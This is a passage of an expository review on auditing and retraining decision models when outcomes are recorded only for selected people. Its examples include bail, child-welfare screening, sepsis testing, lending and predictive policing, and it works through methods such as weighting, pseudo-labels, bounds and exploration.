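Weighting can't correct for missing outcomes in a group where no one ever got a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. Any prediction about them has to extrapolate from people charged with other crimes. De-Arteaga et al. expect such gaps to be common, because experts decide most consistently in the cases they find easiest, and when they always detain a certain kind of defendant, no outcomes are observed for that group.

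They solve this by trusting the experts in those cases. They tested the approach on calls to the Allegheny County child-abuse hotline from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its risk tool, using only the first call about each of 47,305 children. They trained a model to predict whether workers would investigate a call. Where the predicted chance was below 5%, they recorded that the authorities would not have removed the child from home. They could then apply ordinary weighting to the rest.

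This made almost no difference on the real data, because few calls had such a low chance of investigation. The researchers then altered the data so that workers investigated only the calls they were surest about and were right about every call they dismissed. A model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and testing it on investigated calls did not reveal the problem. The experiment shows what the method can do when experts are right, which the researchers ensured by altering the data.

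An audit that treats experts' decisions as correct when they agree can overstate a tool's accuracy. Suppose judges detained all 100 murder defendants in a court's records and the tool flagged 90 of them. The audit would count all 90 flags as correct. If half of those 90 people would have stayed out of trouble after release, the audit would miss 45 false positives.

It is also hard to know when experts agree, because usually only one of them handles each case, and night-shift workers may get different calls than day-shift workers. In their 2021 paper on expert consistency, De-Arteaga and colleagues train a model to predict the experts' decisions and measure how much each expert's past decisions influenced each prediction. A confident prediction that depends on many experts suggests agreement, while one that depends on a single expert may only reflect that person's habits. Since agreement can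 also come from a shared prejudice, they suggest checking whether the decisions experts agree on fall more heavily on some groups, though such a pattern would not be conclusive evidence of prejudice.

### Guessing the missing labels

A pseudo-label is a model's estimate used in place of a missing outcome. When medical records count untested patients as healthy, an under-tested group looks healthier than it is. Chang and Wiens use pseudo-labels to correct such records.

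The method first trains a model on tested patients and uses it to estimate each untested patient's risk. It then retrains the model on the test results and the estimates together, lowering the estimated risk of untested patients whom doctors would normally have tested. This offsets the advantage that frequently tested groups have in the records. The two steps repeat until the estimates settle. For patients whom doctors would never test, the second step changes nothing, so the method adds no information about them.

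In one simulation, doctors tested 25% of patients, and tested one group twice as often as the other although it had half as much disease. A typical model trained only on tested patients ranked a sick patient above a healthy one 82% of the time, compared with 79% for one trained with pseudo-labels and 66% for one that counted untested patients as healthy. But pseudo-labels were more dependable across different versions of the simulated disease, with a worst result of 77%, compared with 62% for training only on tested patients. They also made performance more similar between the two groups.

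Chang and Wiens then used records of 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had been tested for sepsis. They treated the test results as the truth and hid some of them according to invented testing rules. In one of these experiments, pseudo-labels gave a typical ranking score of 62%, compared with 63% from training on all the labels and 59% from the best of the eight other methods. Three of those eight had a smaller gap between Black and white patients than pseudo-labels did. The ranking scores were all low, so the experiment is better evidence about recovering hidden labels than about predicting sepsis.

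The researchers could measure success only because they had nearly all the labels. In a hospital that tests few patients, an auditor who checked a model against pseudo-labels would partly be comparing one model's predictions with another's.

### Could a fairer rule do as well?

Often many models are about equally accurate but give different results for the same people. A search among them may find one with smaller gaps between groups, which is the kind of alternative courts are supposed to consider under American employment law.

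Coston and colleagues (2021) searched for alternatives to COMPAS in this way. They considered only models that used a defendant's age and number of past offences and were about as accurate as COMPAS. The table shows how much higher the average score was for Black defendants than for white defendants, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | COMPAS | Smallest gap among the alternatives | Largest gap among the alternatives |
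|---|---|---|---|
| People with no new arrest | 17.4 | 4.4 | 11.7 |
| People with a new arrest | 15.6 | 4.9 | 12.5 |

All the alternatives had smaller gaps than COMPAS, but none eliminated the gap. ProPublica's data leave out defendants who stayed in jail, and the researchers did not correct for this, so the comparison holds only for people who were released.

They did correct for missing outcomes in a second study, of 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded borrowers, about 67 people, defaulted within five months. Since nobody knew whether the unfunded applicants would have repaid, the researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults from patterns in the real data. They compared models by the gap in average risk scores between applicants from disadvantaged areas and other applicants. Testing on funded applicants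 alone underestimated this gap for every method. Models that used predicted outcomes for unfunded applicants also ranked applicants better than models trained only on funded ones. But the simulated decisions used only recorded information, so the study could not show how unrecorded information would affect the results.

Liu, Molinari and Velez have devised a test that allows for any hidden information. It assumes that the existing rule was right wherever the outcome is missing, which is the assumption most favourable to that rule. If another rule still makes fewer mistakes in both groups, without widening the gap between their selection rates, it is better whatever the missing outcomes were.

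The test works because missing outcomes matter only where the two rules disagree. Suppose they disagree about 100 people in one group, and the outcomes are known for 80. Of those 80, the alternative was right about 60 and the existing rule about 20. Even if the existing rule was right about all 20 people whose outcomes are unknown, it made 60 mistakes among the 100 and the alternative made 40. If only 50 outcomes were known and the alternative was right about 35 of them, the existing rule could have been right about as many as 65 of the 100, and the test would be inconclusive.

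When such an alternative exists, the method identifies one that can be applied without knowing a person's group. Failing to find one shows only that some possible set of missing outcomes would justify the existing rule. The test treats a false positive and a false negative as equally bad. It measures fairness by selection rates, so it cannot establish whether an alternative would bring the groups' error rates closer together. Liu, Molinari and Velez are still preparing software and applications to real data.

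### Choosing a method

An auditor can partly check positivity by counting how many people of each kind have a label. The records cannot show whether officials used information they did not write down. Interviewing the officials or watching them work may be the best way to find out. If they did use such information, a range is safer than a single corrected figure.

| Method | What it assumes | What data it needs | When it fails |
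|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | The record explains who got a label | Records for everyone, and outcomes for some people of every kind | Officials used unrecorded information, or some people almost never get a label |
| Doubly robust estimation | The same, but only one of its two models has to be right | The same | Officials used unrecorded information, or both models are badly wrong |
| Bounds with no assumptions | Nothing about the missing outcomes | Records for everyone, and some outcomes | The range is too wide to answer the question |
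| Bounds with a limit | Unlabelled people differ from similar labelled people by no more than a stated amount | The same, plus a reason for the limit | The limit is too tight |
| Known base rate | The published rate describes the people in the records | A reliable rate from elsewhere | The people in the records are unusual |
| Expert agreement | Experts who agree are right | Past decisions by many experts | Experts share a mistake or a prejudice |
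| Pseudo-labels | Group membership affects who gets tested but not, given the record, who is ill | Test results for some patients of every kind | Doctors never test certain kinds of patient |
| Worst-case comparison of two rules | Both errors are equally bad | Good and bad outcomes among labelled people of every kind | Too many outcomes are missing where the rules disagree |

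## What happens when the next model is built on selected outcomes?

A model's decisions determine which outcomes an organisation records. An auditor who relies on these incomplete records can publish misleading error rates. If the organisation trains its next model on them, they also affect whom it will investigate, release or refuse, and therefore which outcomes it will record and use to train later models.

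*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a deliberately simple example of how badly retraining on selected outcomes can fail. Every applicant for a loan would repay, but 90% are of one type and 10% of another. The lender's model has a single adjustable number. At zero it treats the two types alike, and the higher the number, the more it prefers the rarer type. With everyone's outcomes, the best setting is zero. Suppose the lender starts with a slight preference for the rarer type and approves only those applicants. They all repay, so retraining on their records pushes the number to its maximum. The lender then refuses the other 90% with the highest confidence the model allows. The example relies on a very crude model, but the error arises without dishonesty or any change in applicants' behaviour.

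### Patrols and the records they create

The best-known case of such a loop is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested an algorithm published by PredPol, then one of the largest American vendors, on drug crime records from Oakland, California. They estimated drug use without police data by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's residents. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the rest of the city.

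Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. Finally, they assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The gap between the algorithm's forecasts for the targeted areas and its forecasts for everywhere else kept growing.

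PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime, and The Markup (2021), a news organisation, notes that the study used none of the predictions that the company had made for police. Others objected that people do not always take drugs where they live. Lum answers in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. She adds that the feedback result does not depend on where people take drugs, because targeted patrols would make even representative data unrepresentative. That is right, but the 20% was assumed, so the simulation cannot show how strong the effect is in a real city.

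Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the mechanism with an urn that holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for neighbourhood A and black for neighbourhood B. Each day an officer draws a ball to decide where to go, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B. If the officer spends a share $s$ of days in B, the expected ratio of new B records to new A records is

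$$\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{0.11}{0.10}.$$

The ratio also reflects where the officer patrolled, so the small difference in crime compounds. If police based each month's patrols only on the previous month's records, the odds of a patrol in B would rise by a tenth every month, and an even split would become 92 to 8 after 25 months. The urn keeps old records, so its split changes more slowly, but Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually goes only to B. If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the split settles at a random level. If each starts with one recorded crime, every final split is equally likely, and police never learn that the neighbourhoods are alike.

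Their correction is to throw away some of the crimes that patrols discover. If police go to A on 90% of days, they should drop 90% of the crimes they find there, and 10% of those they find in B. The ratio of the records they keep is then

$$\frac{s\,(1-s)\cdot 0.11}{(1-s)\,s\cdot 0.10},$$

or 11 to 10, whatever the schedule. This is a form of the weighting that auditors use for missing outcomes. For Oakland's two areas with the most recorded drug crime, the estimated crime rates called for 57% of patrols in the first. The uncorrected urn moved towards 100%, and the corrected one settled near 57%. Filtering PredPol's data in the same way brought its forecasts close to the right level too, though they remained noisy. Crimes that residents report don't depend on patrols and need no filter. Including them weakens the loop but doesn't stop it.

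The correction gets slower as patrols become more lopsided. If police spend 99% of their time in one of two equally criminal neighbourhoods, they have to discard about 98% of the crimes they find. The correction also assumes that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere.

Later research, reviewed in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), gives reasons to doubt that assumption. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá and found that forecasts based only on victims' reports still placed too few hotspots in districts where victims report less. Ensign's filter would not help there, because it removes only crimes that police discover. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) likewise describes earlier corrections as tailored to systems trained on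 arrests. Chapman and colleagues scattered simulated crimes at random over a map, and hotspots still formed after 48 days, but none formed when they removed the feedback.

A field trial in Los Angeles looks more reassuring. Brantingham and colleagues compared days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did, and found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests. But they did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use, which is where a feedback loop would appear.

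Semsar and colleagues also simulated policing in Baltimore, where police began using predictive software around 2018. They compared predictive policing with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers wherever past crime was highest. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased. Its bias grew faster, though, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions of the simulation, the feedback loop sent more officers to white neighbourhoods. A city that drops the software but keeps allocating patrols by recorded crime therefore still has a feedback loop, and which neighbourhoods get more patrols depends on the city's records.

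### Equal in the records, unequal outside them

*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows why making the new model's error rates equal across groups can fail to break the loop when the developer checks those rates only on people with labels.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants who would repay a loan, with the same spread of risk scores. In the past, loan officers approved the safest 900 in group A but only the safest 500 in group B. A developer sets a separate threshold for each group so that the new model flags 10% of that group's good borrowers in the records.

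| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers in the records | 900 | 500 |
| Flagged among them | 90 | 50 |
| Good applicants whom officers refused, all with higher scores | 100 | 500 |
| Flagged among all 1,000 good applicants | 190 (19%) | 550 (55%) |

The model satisfies equal opportunity in the records, but it would refuse good applicants from group B almost three times as often as good applicants from group A. The officers gave group A more benefit of the doubt, so the records contain good borrowers with fairly high risk scores from group A but hardly any such borrowers from group B.

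Kallus and Zhou assume that officers relied only on recorded information, so the scores can be right for everybody while only the thresholds are wrong. The problem disappears if past decisions depended only on group membership. If the officers had approved 900 applicants from one group and 500 from the other at random, flagging 10% of good borrowers in the records would have flagged about 10% of all good applicants. The direction of the unfairness depends on what the officers screened for. Kallus and Zhou removed the 10% of customers with the lowest incomes from a set of credit card records. Over a range of thresholds, an adjusted model was then harsher on younger people. When they instead removed the 10% with the lowest income per dependant, it was harsher on older people.

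Their main case is New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police could stop people on reasonable suspicion, question them and sometimes search them. Officers stopped about 600,000 people in 2011 and found no evidence of a crime in around 90% of stops. Kallus and Zhou used past stops to train a hypothetical model that chose whom to stop and search for a weapon. They set its thresholds by race in two ways, one to equalise false positive rates (equal opportunity) and the other to equalise both error rates (equalized odds). They then estimated the error rates for the whole city by reweighting the stops to match the racial makeup of each police precinct's residents. In the table, a false positive is an unarmed person whom the model flags. Each cell gives the rate among people police had stopped, then the estimate for the city.

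| | Equal opportunity: false positive rate | Equal opportunity: false negative rate | Equalized odds: false positive rate | Equalized odds: false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11%, 14% | 19%, 13% | 14%, 17% | 20%, 15% |
| Black Hispanic | 11%, 15% | 26%, 22% | 14%, 19% | 20%, 15% |
| White Hispanic | 11%, 20% | 22%, 11% | 14%, 22% | 20%, 12% |
| Other | 11%, 16% | 13%, 12% | 14%, 17% | 20%, 18% |
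| White | 11%, 11% | 19%, 20% | 14%, 15% | 20%, 22% |

Under equal opportunity, the model would flag 20% of unarmed white Hispanic residents and 11% of unarmed white residents, although the two rates were identical in the training data. Equalized odds would narrow that gap from 9 points to 7, but the model would then miss a larger share of armed white residents than of armed residents in any other group.

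The size of these gaps is uncertain because the reweighting assumes that, within each precinct and race, the people police stopped resemble everyone else in all other recorded respects, including officers' reasons for the stop. Police have no such reasons on file for residents they never stopped.

### When an official's bias helps the group

Rambachan and Roth (2020) seem to contradict this result in *Bias In, Bias Out?*. In their model, the more biased officials are against a group, the more favourably an algorithm trained on the officials' decisions treats that group, an effect they call bias reversal.

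Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black pedestrians look identical on paper, and 140 in each group carry contraband. In each group, 200 people behave in a way officers find suspicious, and 100 of them carry contraband. Of the other 800, 40 do. Officers never record this behavior. They search every Black pedestrian but only the white pedestrians who seem suspicious.

| What the new model predicts | White | Black |
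|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people whom officers searched | 50% (100 of 200) | 14% (140 of 1,000) |
| Whether an officer would search the person | 20% | 100% |
| Contraband, counting anyone not searched as carrying none | 10% | 14% |

In both groups, 14% of people actually carry contraband. A model trained only on searched people greatly overestimates the risk that white pedestrians carry it, because officers chose which white pedestrians to search based on behaviour that the data don't record. Officers searched Black pedestrians indiscriminately, so the records of those searches are representative. If the developer instead trains the model to predict the officers' decisions, or fills in the missing outcomes for unsearched people with zeros, the model reproduces the officers' bias.

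The same reversal can happen in hiring, even though a biased manager produces fewer performance records for the disadvantaged group. If the manager hires Black applicants only when they make an exceptional impression, those hired will tend to do very well. A model trained on employees' performance will overrate other Black applicants who look the same on paper.

Bias reversal needs three conditions:

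- Outcomes exist only for the people officials selected.
- Officials judge risk or ability well but apply a different standard to one group.
- Officials use information that the model does not have.

The result still holds when officials' judgments contain random noise, under a mild condition on the noise. It may change if officials hold stereotypes about a group or judge its members less precisely. The result also assumes accurate labels, so it doesn't cover officers who plant or ignore evidence. If the developer leaves race out of the model, the effect can be in either direction, unless the other inputs reveal race.

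Rambachan and Roth tested the prediction on New York's stop-and-frisk searches from 2008 to 2013. They deleted half of the searches from the data, varying which ones to imitate different levels of bias. As they raised the share of remaining searches that were of Black people from 80% to 95%, a model trained on the results of those searches placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. Models trained on the search decision, or with zeros for the missing results, placed more Black people there.

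The two studies used the same city's data but reached different conclusions, largely because they used it differently. Kallus and Zhou gave their model the reasons officers recorded for each stop. Rambachan and Roth withheld those reasons from theirs, to represent impressions that officers act on but do not record. Kallus and Zhou also adjusted the thresholds by race, while Rambachan and Roth did not. The conclusions are compatible, because bias reversal means only that a model would have been less favourable to the group if officials had been less biased, not that the model is fair.

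Kallus and Zhou's result applies to a lender whose past approvals followed a written scorecard and who now equalises error rates among its borrowers. Rambachan and Roth's result applies to street searches, job interviews and bail hearings, where decision-makers rely on impressions, provided the developer trains on real outcomes and does not fill in the missing ones. Many organisations fall between these two cases. A developer who knows only that past decisions were biased cannot predict which group the next model will favour.

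Bias reversal may also fade once a model takes over the decisions. A firm whose model overrates a group will hire more of its members, see how they perform and correct the estimate, but if the model underrates a group, the firm will hire hardly anyone from it and get almost no evidence to correct the mistake.

### The price of finding out

Suppose a lender's model gives a certain kind of applicant a 20% chance of default, when the true figure is 10%. Under the German loan dataset's costs, where a default loses 5 units and a repaid loan earns 1, the lender refuses all 1,000 such applicants each year, although lending to them would earn 400 units. A trial of 100 loans would lose about 20 units if the model were right. Since it is wrong, the trial would earn about 40 and produce about 10 defaults instead of 20. The trial is worth running, but a lender that strictly follows its model's estimates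 never will, because it expects a loss.

*Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) describes how Kilbertus and colleagues built trial approvals into a lender's everyday rule. A fixed threshold is best when the lender knows everyone's outcome. Kilbertus and colleagues showed that a lender that learns only about the people it approves has to give every applicant some chance of approval to reach the best rule. In their method, the lender updates its rule after each round, gives more weight to outcomes from less likely approvals, and can add a penalty for approving groups at different rates.

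Those weights can become very large and make the rule unstable, so the same applicant may be treated quite differently from one round to the next. Rateike and colleagues therefore also use the records of refused applicants. Their software compresses each record into a short set of numbers and learns to rebuild the record from those numbers and the person's group. Because the group is supplied separately, the numbers need not carry information about it, and the approval rule uses only the numbers. Refused applicants have no repayment label, but the lender's gain from them is always zero, so the software can learn from this value instead.

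The researchers tested both methods on datasets with known outcomes, but revealed an outcome only when the rule approved the person. They ran 200 rounds, starting from a rule that had labelled 10% to 18% of people. Each cell gives the gain per 100 applicants during learning, then the gap between the groups' approval rates in percentage points.

| | Rateike and colleagues | Kilbertus and colleagues, with the fairness penalty | Kilbertus and colleagues, without it |
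|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 6.2, 10.4 | 3.6, 10.8 | 4.6, 14.6 |
| Credit | 20.3, 8.2 | 19.4, 10.2 | 20.4, 10.8 |
| Health care use | 8.0, 10.1 | 6.8, 11.0 | 7.6, 19.1 |

Using the refused applicants' records clearly raised the gain on the COMPAS data and raised it less on the other datasets. The gaps of the two methods that aim for fairness differed by 2 points on the credit data, slightly more than the typical variation across ten repeated runs. On the other two datasets, the difference was smaller than that variation.

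Both methods try to equalise approval rates rather than error rates. Rateike and colleagues justify this by assuming that true ability is spread equally across groups, so a rule based on true ability would also satisfy equal opportunity. Their method also needs each person's sex or race and assumes that decisions do not change the people who apply.

### When a decision changes the applicant

Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so a lender's approvals affect the scores of future applicants. In their paper on long-term fairness, Valdrighi and colleagues propose SELLF, a method for keeping a lending rule fair while this happens. Since the gap in equal opportunity is always zero among people the lender accepted, SELLF uses a second model to predict the outcomes of people the lender refused.

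The guesses bring their own distortion. For the simplest fairness measure, the difference between the groups' shares of qualified people, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (r_1\varepsilon_1 - r_0\varepsilon_0),$$

where $r$ is the share of a group that the lender refuses and $\varepsilon$ is the average error of the guesses about those refused. Suppose the guesses overstate the share of qualified people by 10 points in both groups, but the lender refuses 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. The measured gap is then 4 points too high, even though the guesses are equally good for both groups. The lender can reduce the distortion by guessing better or by refusing fewer people from the group it guesses badly.

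SELLF estimates the guessing error by weighting past approvals. It also penalises rules that separate approved and refused applicants so sharply that the lender can learn little about one group from the other. This penalty leads the lender to approve some doubtful applicants.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested SELLF in three simulations, with starting populations based on American credit scores, the COMPAS data and Brazil's national school exam. In lending, the gap is in the share of creditworthy people approved; in bail, it is in the share of correct decisions; and in school admission, it is in the share of students who would pass the exam. The lender started with 1,000 units, and the table gives its average funds over time.

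| | Lending: gap | Lending: funds | Bail: gap | School: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward only (PPO) | 38 points | 1,625 | 9 points | 15 points |
| Corrects fairness among accepted people (POCAR) | 37 points | 1,627 | 6 points | 14 points |
| The same method, given everyone's outcome | 5 points | 1,157 | 8 points | 12 points |
| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 | 5 points | 12 points |
| SELLF, but refusing anyone with under a 25% chance of approval | 5 points | 1,326 | 2 points | 14 points |

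In lending, correcting fairness among accepted people achieved nothing, as the theory predicts. SELLF matched the method that knew every outcome and kept more of the lender's money, partly because it approved more people. (The paper's text gives SELLF's gap as 5 points, not 3.) Fairness was still expensive for the lender, whose funds averaged 246 above their starting point, compared with 625 when it ignored fairness. In school admission, no method reached the target of 5 points, and the students' starting positions mattered more than the decisions.

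The researchers wrote the rules for how people's scores change, but real borrowers may respond differently. SELLF also learns by making decisions about people. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be infeasible where the stakes are high, and suggest adapting the method to historical data.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* offers a way to retrain without random approvals. The lender states a range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying, and the new model minimises its errors under roughly the worst case within that range. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the result of each retraining then stays within a limited distance of what the lender would have got with everyone's outcomes. This limit is larger when the lender refuses more people or states wider ranges. In a simulated lending test, the method came close to retraining with complete records. Past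 approvals can narrow the ranges if the lender assumes that people's chances of repaying change only gradually from one model to the next, but not for kinds of applicant it has never approved.
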